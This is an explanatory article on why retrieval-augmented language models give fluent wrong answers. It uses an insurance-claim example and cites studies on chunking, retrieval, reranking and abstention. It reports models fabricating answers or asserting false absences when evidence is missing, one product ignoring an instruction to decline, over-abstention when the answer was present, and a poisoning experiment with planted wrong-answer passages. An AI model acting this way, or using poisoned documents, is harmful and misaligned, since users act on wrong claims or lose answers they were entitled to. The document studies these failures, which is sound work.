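# Retrieval failure behind fluent wrong answers from language models, and whether allowing "I don't know" reduces harm

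## How an assistant answers from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which dates from 2020, is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Before the model writes anything, other software searches a document collection for text related to the question and adds what it finds to the model's input. RAG is useful because a language model on its own has only parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, which stops at a cutoff date and leaves out material such as an insurer's internal files. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of AI research tools for lawyers, compares adding retrieval to moving from a closed-book to an open-book setting.

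Suppose a claims officer at an Indian insurer wants to know whether a household policy covers water damage from a burst geyser (water heater). Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use this question to trace what a RAG system does. In their example, an exclusion clause in the policy rules out cover for the damage.

### From the policy wording to the answer

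The system indexes its documents long before the officer types anything. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, separate this indexing phase from the phase in which the system answers. Indexing begins with chunking, in which software converts each document to plain text and cuts it into pieces small enough to index and retrieve on their own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends cutting at meaningful boundaries, such as the ends of sentences or sections, and letting neighbouring chunks overlap a little. OpenAI's file-search tool defaults to chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with neighbouring chunks sharing 400 tokens. At those settings, a policy wording of 20,000 tokens would produce about fifty chunks. The clause covering escaping water may well be in one chunk and the list of exclusions in another, pages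 away.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers (256 of them in OpenAI's default), with similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. The system stores the vectors in a vector database. Many systems also keep a keyword index, often using BM25, which ranks chunks by the terms they share with the query. Embeddings can match "burst geyser" to a clause about "escape of water from a heating appliance", while the keyword index is better at finding exact strings such as a claim number.

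The retriever, the component that picks passages, turns the question into a vector with the same embedding model used for the chunks and looks for the chunks nearest to it. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a chunk vector c, it equals q·c / (‖q‖‖c‖), which reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction. The retriever passes on the k chunks with the highest scores. Because the score measures only resemblance, the retriever can select a chunk that doesn't answer the question and miss one that does but is worded differently, such as an exclusion for "gradual deterioration of fixed appliances".

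Products add steps around this core. OpenAI's tool rewrites the question, splits a complex one into several searches, and runs keyword and semantic searches together. An access filter may remove chunks that the officer has no right to see. In the insurance example, she may open claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. A second model, the reranker, then reorders the remaining chunks. It usually processes the question and a chunk together, which allows a finer judgement than comparing two separately computed vectors. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built on the pattern now common in industry, with the reranker directly before the language model. Only the top-ranked chunks reach the language model, with a default limit of 20 in OpenAI's tool.

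Those chunks form the context, which the software joins to the operator's instructions and the officer's question. The model processes all of this as one sequence and generates the answer token by token, adding citations if the instructions call for them. It can still draw on its parametric knowledge, so an instruction to use only the supplied documents makes an answer from memory less likely but doesn't rule it out. A search agent repeats the cycle several times, deciding after each search whether to search again or answer. The officer sees only a fluent paragraph with a source beside it.

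### Sufficient context

A good answer depends heavily on the passages the model receives, and relevance is a poor guide to whether they contain the answer. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. One passage places the room at CERN. Another explains what a 404 error means and lists common causes, such as a mistyped address, which is relevant but doesn't help answer the question.

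Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a sharper test. A context C is sufficient for a question Q exactly when some answer A′ to Q is plausible given the information in C. "Plausible" here means an answer of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. Less formally, the context must contain everything needed for a definite answer, and text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory fails.

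Suppose the question is which country Bob lives in, and the context contains only the sentence "Bob lives in Paris". Joren and colleagues count this context as insufficient, because Bob might live in Paris, France, or in Paris, Texas. If the context adds that Bob took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. A context can therefore be sufficient even when the answer depends on some reasoning and ordinary knowledge of the world. It is insufficient when the answer depends on an unsupported assumption, such as that Bob was born in the same place as his mother.

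A sufficiency test checks whether the context supports some definite answer, even a false one, so it can be applied without knowing the right answer. An entailment test, by contrast, checks whether the context supports an answer already known. Joren and colleagues designed their test this way because a live system has no answer key and the keys in test collections contain mistakes. They also showed that the test is workable. On 115 question-and-context pairs with human labels, Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example and no answers, agreed with the labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for simply checking whether the known answer appeared in the context. The set is small, though they filled it with hard cases, including contexts that mention the right names without settling the answer.

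The geyser question exposes a weakness in the definition of sufficient context. Suppose the retriever finds the clause that covers escaping water but misses the exclusion. By the informal wording, the context is insufficient because necessary information is missing. But "covered" is a plausible answer from the retrieved text, and a rater who sees only the question and the context would have to suspect that an exclusion exists elsewhere to rate the context insufficient. Amendments and later court rulings pose the same problem, because nothing in the context shows that they are missing. Detecting these omissions requires a different measure, context recall, which is the share of the needed evidence that reached the context. Someone has to know which evidence the question needs to compute it.

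### Four errors with one name

People call almost any bad answer from a language model a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds no agreed definition among researchers, and vendors also use the word inconsistently. *Hallucination-Free?* cites one executive at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters who seemed to reserve the word for invented cases and statutes, and another who applied it to any plausible but false response. LexisNexis, a competitor, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim that is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. The word covers at least four different errors, and a single answer can contain more than one.

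The plainest is a false answer. The assistant tells the officer that the policy covers the damage, and it does not.

A grounding violation is an answer that the documents do not support, whether or not it is true. If the exclusion clause never reached the model, and the model answers "not covered" because household policies often exclude such damage, the officer gets a true answer that the documents do not support. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), who work for a RAG vendor, use the term parametric leakage in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* for the mechanism behind most of these cases, in which the model answers from its training rather than from the documents. They make a good argument that this matters even when the answer is right, because the same behaviour produces confident fabrications wherever training did not supply the fact. Accuracy tests on public facts miss the problem because the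 model's memory of those facts is often correct.

Researchers also conflate falsehood with lack of support. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out that a reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. Under a strict faithfulness rule, one unsupported claim makes the whole answer a hallucination, while a factual correctness rule requires a contradiction or an untrue specific claim. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails the first rule but passes the second. They had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and compared automatic graders with those labels. For most pairings of grader and answering model, replacing a faithfulness-style prompt with a factual one improved agreement with the human labels and reduced the grader's tendency to mark correct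 answers as hallucinations. The questions tested general knowledge, where the aim is a true answer. For RAG, Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right thing to measure.

But an answer can be faithful to a document that is wrong or out of date. If the retriever returns last year's wording, which lacks the insurer's new exclusion, the assistant can report it accurately and still mislead the officer. Documents in law and medicine often become outdated. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine of judicial deference to federal agencies, so older texts that describe the doctrine as current law are now misleading. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals across medicine, law, software and platform policy, and gave models genuine but superseded documents. In medicine, a single outdated document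 overturned 74 of the 83 answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without any document. *AuditKIT* (2026), which describes software for testing retrieval systems, adds that a grounded answer can rest on a source the user had no authority to see.

A true answer can also carry the wrong source, as when the assistant correctly says "not covered" but cites the clause on floods. *Hallucination-Free?* calls such an answer "misgrounded" and gives the example of a correct statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, cited to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The evaluation counts this as a hallucination, but it classes a true statement with no citation as incomplete, because it makes no false claim about a source. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) reports an experiment on how loosely models attach citations, in which the experimenters added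 four words to passages otherwise unrelated to the claim. On two of the four datasets, about one in seven of the baseline model's cited sentences pointed to such a passage. On RAGTruth, a collection built for studying hallucination, the rate was about 3%, so the rate on one set of documents is a poor guide to the rate on another.

### The six outcomes

Rashtchian and Juan sort responses into correct, wrong (which they label "hallucinate") and declined. Each can occur with sufficient or insufficient context, giving six possible outcomes, shown here for the geyser question.

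| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Context sufficient** | The exclusion clause is in the context, and the assistant answers "not covered". | The clause is in the context, and the assistant answers "covered". | The clause is in the context, and the assistant says it cannot tell. |
| **Context insufficient** | The clause is missing, and the assistant answers "not covered" from parametric knowledge or by luck. | The clause is missing, and the assistant answers "covered". | The clause is missing, and the assistant says it cannot tell. |

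A grounding violation that happens to be true falls under "correct" in the lower row. An answer faithful to an outdated policy falls under "wrong" in the upper row, because context can count as sufficient even when the answer it contains is false. That cell also includes answers in which the model misread a good document, although one error calls for replacing the old policy and the other for improving the model. The table does not cover wrong citations.

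Researchers disagree about whether an assistant should answer correctly from what it already knows when the retrieved context is insufficient. Joren and colleagues think it should answer whenever the context and its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, are together enough. They trace many of these correct answers to training. Others come from yes-or-no questions, where a guess has an even chance, or from contexts that supply part of the answer while the model supplies the rest. A stricter standard comes from do Rosario and colleagues, who use canary questions, whose answers they have checked are absent from the document collection. They penalise a true answer to one as heavily as a false answer. The right standard depends on what the assistant is for. An insurer has good reason to prefer the strict rule, because general knowledge of insurance cannot establish what a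 particular policy excludes. The lenient rule carries little risk for someone asking for the capital of Peru.

Whether declining is right also depends on what was retrieved. If the exclusion clause is in the context and the model could have answered correctly from it, "I cannot tell" is over-abstention. In pilot runs, Do Rosario and colleagues saw this often enough that they started reporting abstention separately. If the clause is missing, declining is a sound response to that context, but the collection may still hold the answer. Leung and colleagues asked their system which platform a company called Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019. It was an online booking platform, according to the document, but chunking had cut that sentence off, and the system replied that the platform "is not specified". "I don't know" would have been true, but the actual reply was false as a statement about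 the document, and a user had no way to notice.

The opposite mistake is to treat missing information as evidence that something did not happen. The same researchers asked how much a firm called Green Fields had raised in December 2018. The documents did not record the amount, but the system answered that the firm had raised nothing.

None of these outcomes harms anyone until somebody acts on it. An officer who reads a wrong answer and discards it loses only a few seconds. Darapaneni and colleagues treat a generated answer as a draft until someone relies on it, sends it to a person or system that did not request it, or stores it outside the session. In their example, the answer stops being a draft when the officer writes the decision on the claim file, because a policyholder's claim then depends on it. Storage matters because some systems cache answers and serve them to the next officer who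 asks something similar. That officer may act on a mistake from an exchange she never saw.

A declined answer can also cause harm, depending on what the officer does next. She may leave the claim open while the policyholder lives under a wet ceiling. She may guess, or ask a colleague who remembers the old wording.

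## How retrieval can fail without any visible sign

A keyword search for a term that appears nowhere in a collection returns an empty page, so the user can tell that something is missing. Vector search returns results even when nothing in the collection answers the question, because the retriever picks the k chunks with the highest cosine similarity to the question, however low that similarity is. A system reports "nothing found" only if its builders have added a rule for that case.

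Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, measured how similar retrieved passages are to a question when the collection does or doesn't contain the answer. They ran a small assistant on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, over 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles. When the collection held the answer, the best passage had an average similarity of 0.60 to the question. When they asked about articles they had left out, the retriever still returned passages, and the best averaged 0.44. When the articles covered the topic but didn't give the answer, the best passage averaged 0.56, barely below the figure for questions with an answer.

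### How the wrong chunk wins

For the geyser question, a simplified embedding model could represent each text with just three numbers, standing roughly for appliances, water damage and exclusions. (In real models, single numbers rarely have such clear meanings.) The officer's question becomes the vector (2, 2, 1), whose length is √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3. Each chunk's similarity to the question is the dot product of their vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

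| Chunk | Vector | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| How to report a burst geyser | (2, 2, 0) | 8 / (3√8) = 0.94 |
| Flood cover and its limits | (0, 2, 1) | 5 / (3√5) = 0.75 |
| Exclusion for gradual deterioration of fixed appliances | (1, 0, 2) | 4 / (3√5) = 0.60 |

With k = 2, the retriever passes on the reporting procedure and the flood clause. The exclusion, which decides the claim, ranks third and is left out. If someone deleted the exclusion from the collection, the retriever would return the same two chunks with the same scores, so the output doesn't show whether the exclusion was missed or never existed.

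Recall at k is the share of test questions for which the needed item is among the k items retrieved. If each of N questions needs one item, yᵢ, and the retriever returns the set Rᵢ of k items for question i, then recall@k = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ ∈ Rᵢ]. For the geyser question alone, it is 0 at k = 2 and 1 at k = 3. Like context recall, it requires a list of the needed items, so nobody can compute it for live questions.

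In real systems, the wrong source can outscore the right one by a tiny margin. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, give the example of a question about which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. The table for that quarter contains the answer and scores 0.88. A table for other periods scores 0.89 because its entry of 14 days is close in meaning to "two weeks".

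The test by Tian and colleagues has 209 questions and pairs each table that holds an answer with near-copies that lack it. The best retriever ranked a table from the right family (the answer table or one of its near-copies) first for 67.0% of the questions, but ranked the answer table itself first for only 18.2%, about what a random pick within the family would achieve. Given only the answer table, a language model scored 0.755 on F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Given the top five retrieved tables, it scored 0.330. The researchers designed the near-copies to confuse a retriever, but the gap also appeared in a smaller set of naturally occurring tables, where one retriever ranked the right family first 94.8% of the time and the answer table first 14.3% of the time.

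Text documents pose a milder form of the same problem. *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 retrieval systems on 415 intelligence reports. Every system had a chunk from the right report in its top ten for at least 93% of questions. Finding the passages that held the answer was harder. The best systems scored about 0.79 out of 1 on nDCG@10, which gives more credit the higher the needed passages rank. This kind of miss is hard to catch because the officer who glances at the source sees the name of the correct policy.

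Better embeddings will reduce these errors but cannot remove them all. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that for any fixed vector length, there are collections in which no query can return certain sets of documents as its top k results. For example, suppose each vector is a single number and three documents sit at 1, 2 and 3 on a line. No query has 1 and 3 as its two nearest documents, because 2 is always closer than one of them. A question that needs both outer documents will therefore fail at k = 2, however good the model is. The proof applies to systems that use one vector per text, and it doesn't predict which real questions will fail.

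### From chunking to reranking

Leung and colleagues traced 377 wrong answers by hand to the earliest stage that went wrong. They labelled 284 of them, about three quarters, as starting in chunking, retrieval or reranking, before the language model began writing.

In the Sunrise Holidays case, the cut removed the sentence containing "online booking platform" but left the next one, about how the launch of "this user-friendly platform" drew in customers. The remaining text came from the right document and was close enough to the question for the retriever to select it. A cut can also separate a fact from the name it belongs to. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system retrieved a chunk that gave the country's location as the cause in general terms. The next chunk contained the expected reason, that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where 60% of the world's typhoons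 form. The retriever scored that chunk low because it never named the Philippines, and the system gave a vague answer about location, climate and topography.

Overlapping chunks and larger chunks both help with such cuts, but larger chunks cause other problems. An embedding model compresses text of any length into a fixed-size vector (*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, 2026), so a chunk on five topics matches each weakly. The extra text can also mislead the language model. Leung and colleagues asked what system a cleaning company used to safeguard assets and ensure financial accuracy. The documents did not contain the answer, but a long chunk mentioned plans for risk management, and the model gave those plans as its answer.

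Some answers are lost before any search takes place. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split passages into chunks without overlap and discarded very short leftovers, a common way to remove clutter. This lost the answers to 23 of 500 test questions with 80-token chunks, and to three with 140-token chunks.

Retrieval often fails on questions with two parts. Leung and colleagues asked about large-scale financing by Vanguard Media Group in 2019 and Energex Corp. in 2021. All the top-ranked chunks were about only one of the two companies. The answer described Vanguard's $200 million purchase of a film studio, when the correct figure was $100 million in capital raised. In another case, they asked for the sentences given to two defendants and got only one, with no hint that the other was missing. Everyday wording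 also causes retrieval failures. In *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026), a study of agricultural advice systems, embedding search scored 0.970 on safety questions and 0.093 on questions phrased the way farmers speak.

The reranker can then discard relevant chunks that the retriever found. When asked which defendant, H. Price or G. Torres, had the longer sentence, the system retrieved the chunk with Price's eight years but ranked it below the cutoff. It replied that Torres's four years was longer but added that the context did not mention Price's sentence, so a careful reader could catch the error. The system gave no such clue when it said that a retailer traded on the New York Stock Exchange. It made this error because irrelevant chunks near the top of the ranking mentioned New York, though the documents named no exchange.

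For current models, a missing passage can lower scores far more than irrelevant text in the context. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests models on questions about long documents and compares their answers from retrieved pages with their answers from oracle context, pages known to hold the evidence. When the top three retrieved pages included every needed page, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with oracle context. When the retriever missed a needed page, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. The older Gemini 2.5 models scored about 20 points or more lower even when every needed page was retrieved.

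### Faults in the collection

Better search cannot help if the answer is not in the collection. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) reports a small test in which five of 51 questions had no answer in the document. The assistant with embedding search answered four of the five anyway. For two other questions, the conversion from PDF to text had damaged the evidence, so the answer was in the PDF but not in the index. The model can seldom tell from retrieved text that an answer is missing, because few documents state what they leave out. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer.

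Old documents are a problem because similarity does not account for dates. Last year's policy and this year's may differ in one clause, which gives them almost the same vector, and the retriever may return either. Screening updates automatically is hard. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested whether a model trained to classify whether one text follows from another could flag updates that quietly changed a fact. It got an AUROC of 0.18. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a true case above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0.18 is much worse. The model classified a near-copy with one altered fact as following from the original.

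When two documents conflict, the retriever favours the one that resembles the question more closely. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis exploited this. For each of 30 questions that their assistant had answered correctly, they added five short passages that restated the question and asserted a wrong answer. The assistant then answered none of the questions correctly. It gave the planted answer 14 times, and 13 of those passed every check the researchers had set up. A genuine but outdated FAQ page that repeats the customer's question word for word could have a similar effect.

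### What the logs show

A well-kept log records the question, any rewritten version of it, the chunks returned with their scores, the reranked order and the text sent to the model. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also recommend recording the version of the collection and whether the system answered or declined, but several of these faults leave no trace even in a log that includes both.

| Fault | Trace in the logs |
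|---|---|
| Indexing discards a chunk | Only if the indexing software lists what it discards |
| A cut separates a fact from its name | The retrieved half is there to read, but the other half has no entry |
| The retriever misses a chunk | None beyond the list of other chunks it returned |
| The reranker drops a needed chunk | Yes: the chunk is among the candidates but not in the context |
| The collection never held the answer | At most a low top score |
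| The document is out of date | A date or version number, if the index stores one |
| Two documents conflict | Both texts, if the retriever returned both |

Even when a trace exists, someone can use it to spot a retrieval failure only if they know which chunk the question needed. Monitoring scores may also mislead. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) reports a test of ordinary vector retrieval on 60 questions about company records. With five documents per question, the answers scored 0.082 for correctness and 0.858 for faithfulness. The model reported its documents accurately, but most of them were the wrong ones. An operator who tracked only faithfulness would have thought the system was working well. Some monitoring software also scores an answer's relevance by its similarity to the question. *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic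 Advising System for Course Selection* (2026) warns that a plausible but unsupported answer can score high on that measure.

### Why retrieving more is no cure

If the exclusion clause ranks third, raising k from 2 to 3 solves the problem. Muthyam tested how much raising k helps, using 500 questions on a collection of 20,958 passages. The figures below are averages over several chunk sizes, with and without reranking.

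| Chunks retrieved (k) | Right source passage found | Answer in the text given to the model | F1 of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 |

Each extra chunk made it more likely that the retrieved text contained the answer, but the model answered best with three chunks (k = 3) and did worse at k = 5 than at k = 2. Muthyam suggests that the added text diluted the model's attention or competed with the right passage.

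Truncated input may explain part of the drop. The language model was FLAN-T5-base, a small model from 2022, and the software cut off its input at 512 tokens. The prompt put the question after the retrieved text, so a long context could have pushed the question past the limit. The scores also fluctuate more than gradual distraction would explain. With 140-token chunks and no reranking, F1 rose from 0.322 at k = 4 to 0.524 at k = 5.

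But the pattern also appears where the input limit is less of a concern. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used a model with room for 4,096 tokens. It answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly with three passages and 52% with five, although the needed passage was present 98% of the time in both cases. In *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers were best at k = 3 in one specialist field and k = 5 in another. Larger models are also affected. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5's score on questions about contracts fell from 68.5 with one distracting passage to 40.8 with fifty, and the three other models tested each lost at least 24 points.

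Retrieving more chunks can also improve results. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 36.6 with one chunk to 47.1 with five, then stayed between 47 and 49 with up to thirty. Leung and colleagues cut their system's errors from 832 to 534, out of 3,108 questions, by splitting documents at sentence boundaries and passing more chunks to the model. Because they made both changes at once, it is unknown how much the extra chunks contributed. Retrieving more seems to help as long as it brings in missing evidence. After that point, the harm ranges from none to severe, depending on the model and the documents, and a team can only find the point by testing its own system.

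Retrieving more documents may also fail to bring in the evidence. In the test on company records, retrieving twenty documents instead of five raised correctness only from 0.082 to 0.112, while faithfulness increased slightly to 0.887.

### Hybrid search

Hybrid search merges the rankings from a keyword search and an embedding search, on the reasoning that the two methods miss different questions. According to *PILLAR* (2026), the major search engines now include hybrid search as standard, and Anthropic reported that adding keyword search cut failures in the top 20 results from 3.7% to 2.9%. In the agricultural study, hybrid search found the needed document in the top ten for 53.9% of questions, compared with 50.6% and 46.4% for the individual methods. It still did poorly on farmers' everyday phrasing and on questions that required connecting several facts, where both methods failed.

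Many products merge the rankings by reciprocal rank fusion. Each document receives 1/(60 + r) from each search, where r is its rank there, and the software adds the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a document ranked third by one search and seventh by the other gets 1/63 + 1/67 = 0.0308, which places it above a document ranked first by one and hundredth by the other, with 1/61 + 1/160 = 0.0226. The method favors documents that both searches rank well, which is a drawback when only one search has found the right clause. It also uses only the ranks and not the underlying scores, so a near-perfect match in first place counts the same as a marginal one.

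In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) compared hybrid search, which merges keyword and embedding results, with embedding search alone on seven test collections. The best merging method, a weighted average of scores, beat embedding search on average in every collection, but it ranked relevant documents lower on 8% to 21% of individual questions. Merging did the most harm where keyword search alone had found something relevant, and the merged ranking was worse than the keyword ranking for 87% to 95% of those questions. Reciprocal rank fusion, another merging method, did worse than embedding search alone on five of the seven collections. On up to 34% of questions, depending on the collection, neither search had anything relevant in its top ten, and merging rarely fixed this. In most of the cases where merging did harm, the relevant documents moved down but stayed in the top ten. Chauhan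 and Agarwal did not test whether the final answers got worse.

### Similarity thresholds

Vector search never returns an empty page, but a system can decline to answer whenever the best chunk scores below a set threshold. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set theirs at about 0.50 to let through at least 90% of answerable questions. It rejected 88% of questions about articles outside the collection, but only 28% of unanswerable questions on covered topics. An insurer's assistant would mostly face the second kind, since its users ask about insurance and its documents are full of text about water damage. Adding the threshold to the other safeguards in Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's assistant also reduced correct answers by 2 to 8 percentage points.

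A similarity threshold that works for one embedding model can be useless for another. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six models on the same sentence pairs, about a quarter of which people had rated as highly similar. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another. If a team replaces its embedding model and keeps the old threshold, the check may stop rejecting anything, and no error message will appear. Tacheny shows that fitting each model's scores to human ratings makes the scores comparable across models. However, those ratings measure how similar two sentences are, and a chunk can be very similar to a question without answering it.

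The top score may not be a useful sign of retrieval quality. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) examined questions that take reasoning to match with the right document. For one of the 11 retrievers tested, a correct answer was less likely when the top score was higher. The gap between the first and twenty-fifth scores tracked retrieval quality better, but still only loosely. *Signed but Steerable* compared methods for detecting unanswerable questions on two datasets, and the method that did best on one did worst on the other. A team has to set the cutoff for any score using its own documents and questions.

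### Reranking

Rerankers can do better because they process the question and the chunk together, provided they use the right criterion. Tian and colleagues had a reranker judge whether each table could answer the question, and the right table then ranked first for 57.4% of questions, up from 18.2%. Hybrid search had not achieved that gain. Muthyam's reranker, which used much the same similarity signal as the first search, changed almost nothing.

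Reranking also improves answers less than it improves retrieval. *Out of Style* (2025) tested rerankers on questions in their original wording and found an average improvement of 7.40% in retrieval but only 1.83% in the answers. One possible reason comes from *The Distracting Effect* (2025), which found that irrelevant passages ranked near the top mislead a language model most, and that after reranking, the irrelevant passages at the top were more misleading on average. An irrelevant passage that both the retriever and the reranker score highly is likely to mislead the language model.

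A reranker also works only on the candidates it receives. If the first search returns 100 chunks and the exclusion clause ranks 150th, the clause stays out of the context, and the officer reads an answer drawn from the flood clause.

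## What the model does when evidence is missing and when it is present

If the exclusion clause isn't in the context, the language model is the last part of the system that could prevent a wrong answer. It could warn the officer that a clause about floods doesn't settle a claim about a burst geyser. In tests, models often answer anyway, and they are right often enough that operators may not notice they are answering without the evidence. Models also make mistakes when the right clause is in the context, though large models do so less often.

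### Right answers from insufficient context

Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024 on questions from three public collections and separated the results by whether the context was sufficient. FreshQA pairs questions whose answers change over time with web pages chosen by hand to support the answers. Many questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue require facts from several passages. A rater model judged 77.4% of the FreshQA contexts sufficient, but fewer than half of those in the other two collections. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers with sufficient context, followed by the percentage with insufficient context.

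| Model | FreshQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 67.5 / 49.4 | 83.4 / 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 71.9 / 59.5 | 83.4 / 61.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 66.7 / 38.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 64.1 / 37.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 |

Every model did better with sufficient context, but the three large ones still answered roughly 35% to 62% of the questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think parametric knowledge explains most of these answers. GPT-4o, for instance, answered 48.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no documents. But many correct answers remained after they excluded the questions a model could answer without documents, so something else must have contributed.

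Some of these answers were lucky guesses, and others came from contexts that held part of the answer. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context described this as a video game and mentioned that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but it didn't link the two facts, which a model can easily do. In a harder case, the context listed the actresses in a film, but the question was which role one of them had played in a television series. Some apparent successes were labelling mistakes, in which the rater misjudged the context or the grader accepted a wrong answer.

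The success rate therefore depends heavily on the questions. Joren and colleagues also tested the models on the 115 hard question-and-context pairs that people had labelled. On the 52 pairs with insufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each right 9.6% of the time, and GPT-4o 23.1%. All three declined at least half of these questions, but Gemini gave 21 wrong answers, Claude 19 and GPT-4o 8. Questions about an insurer's own policies probably resemble this harder set, because a model is unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

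Joren and colleagues also report that retrieved text made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that any context at all increases a model's confidence.

These drops are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which questions they cover. Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA, where a model without documents has good reason to decline because the answers keep changing. Most of the FreshQA contexts were sufficient, so a large drop across the whole collection would be welcome. But the table implies that Claude answered about 64% of all FreshQA questions correctly with documents (0.774 × 73.1 + 0.226 × 33.3), so it can't have declined 52% of them. The figures with retrieval may cover only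 the questions with insufficient context. If so, the models answered many questions they should have declined, but the figures with and without retrieval cover different sets of questions, so comparing them can't show how much retrieval changed how often the models declined.

### Three commercial products in August 2026

More recently, Do Rosario and colleagues tested three commercial RAG products in August 2026. They work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three. They took 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, a public test set, collected one web document for each, and loaded the same documents into every product. They then found that 18 documents lacked the answer, and kept the matching questions as canaries. Each system went through all the questions three times, which gave 54 canary trials per system. Three language models from different companies graded the answers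 without knowing which system had produced them, and all three agreed on 98.9% of the answers. The baseline was GPT-5.4 without any documents.

| System | Language model | Correct | Declined | Canary trials answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) |
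| No retrieval | GPT-5.4 | 28.6% | 16.0% | not applicable |

Retrieval had by far the largest effect, cutting wrong answers from about 56% to between 2% and 3%. When the products answered, they were right 97% to 98% of the time. They were nearly equal on these figures and differed mainly in what they did when the documents held no answer.

The Gemini system gave 53 canary answers, of which 33 were true. Six of OpenAI's 12 and six of CustomGPT.ai's 9 were also true. The questions concerned public facts, which the models could have learned in training. The study by do Rosario and colleagues didn't test private documents, such as contracts or medical records, where a model's memory would help less.

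The three systems didn't receive the same instructions. With every question, the researchers instructed the OpenAI and Gemini systems to rely on the documents and gave them a phrase for declining. CustomGPT.ai's product doesn't accept a message of this kind, and the instructions set for the project left out the part about declining, which the researchers discovered only after the test. The Gemini system thus answered nearly every canary despite an explicit instruction to decline, while CustomGPT.ai's product declined most of them without one. This makes the gap between those two more striking, but the rates at which the OpenAI and Gemini systems declined partly reflect the prompt. The results also depend on the settings, since the researchers turned reasoning off or to its lowest level and, because of Google's usage limits, used a Flash model instead of the larger Pro.

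Eighteen canaries are too few to rank the two more cautious products, which differ by only one canary (three against four). The gap between Gemini and the others is far too large to be due to chance. The 95% interval for Gemini's rate is 90.2% to 99.7%, while the upper limit of OpenAI's interval is 34.9%.

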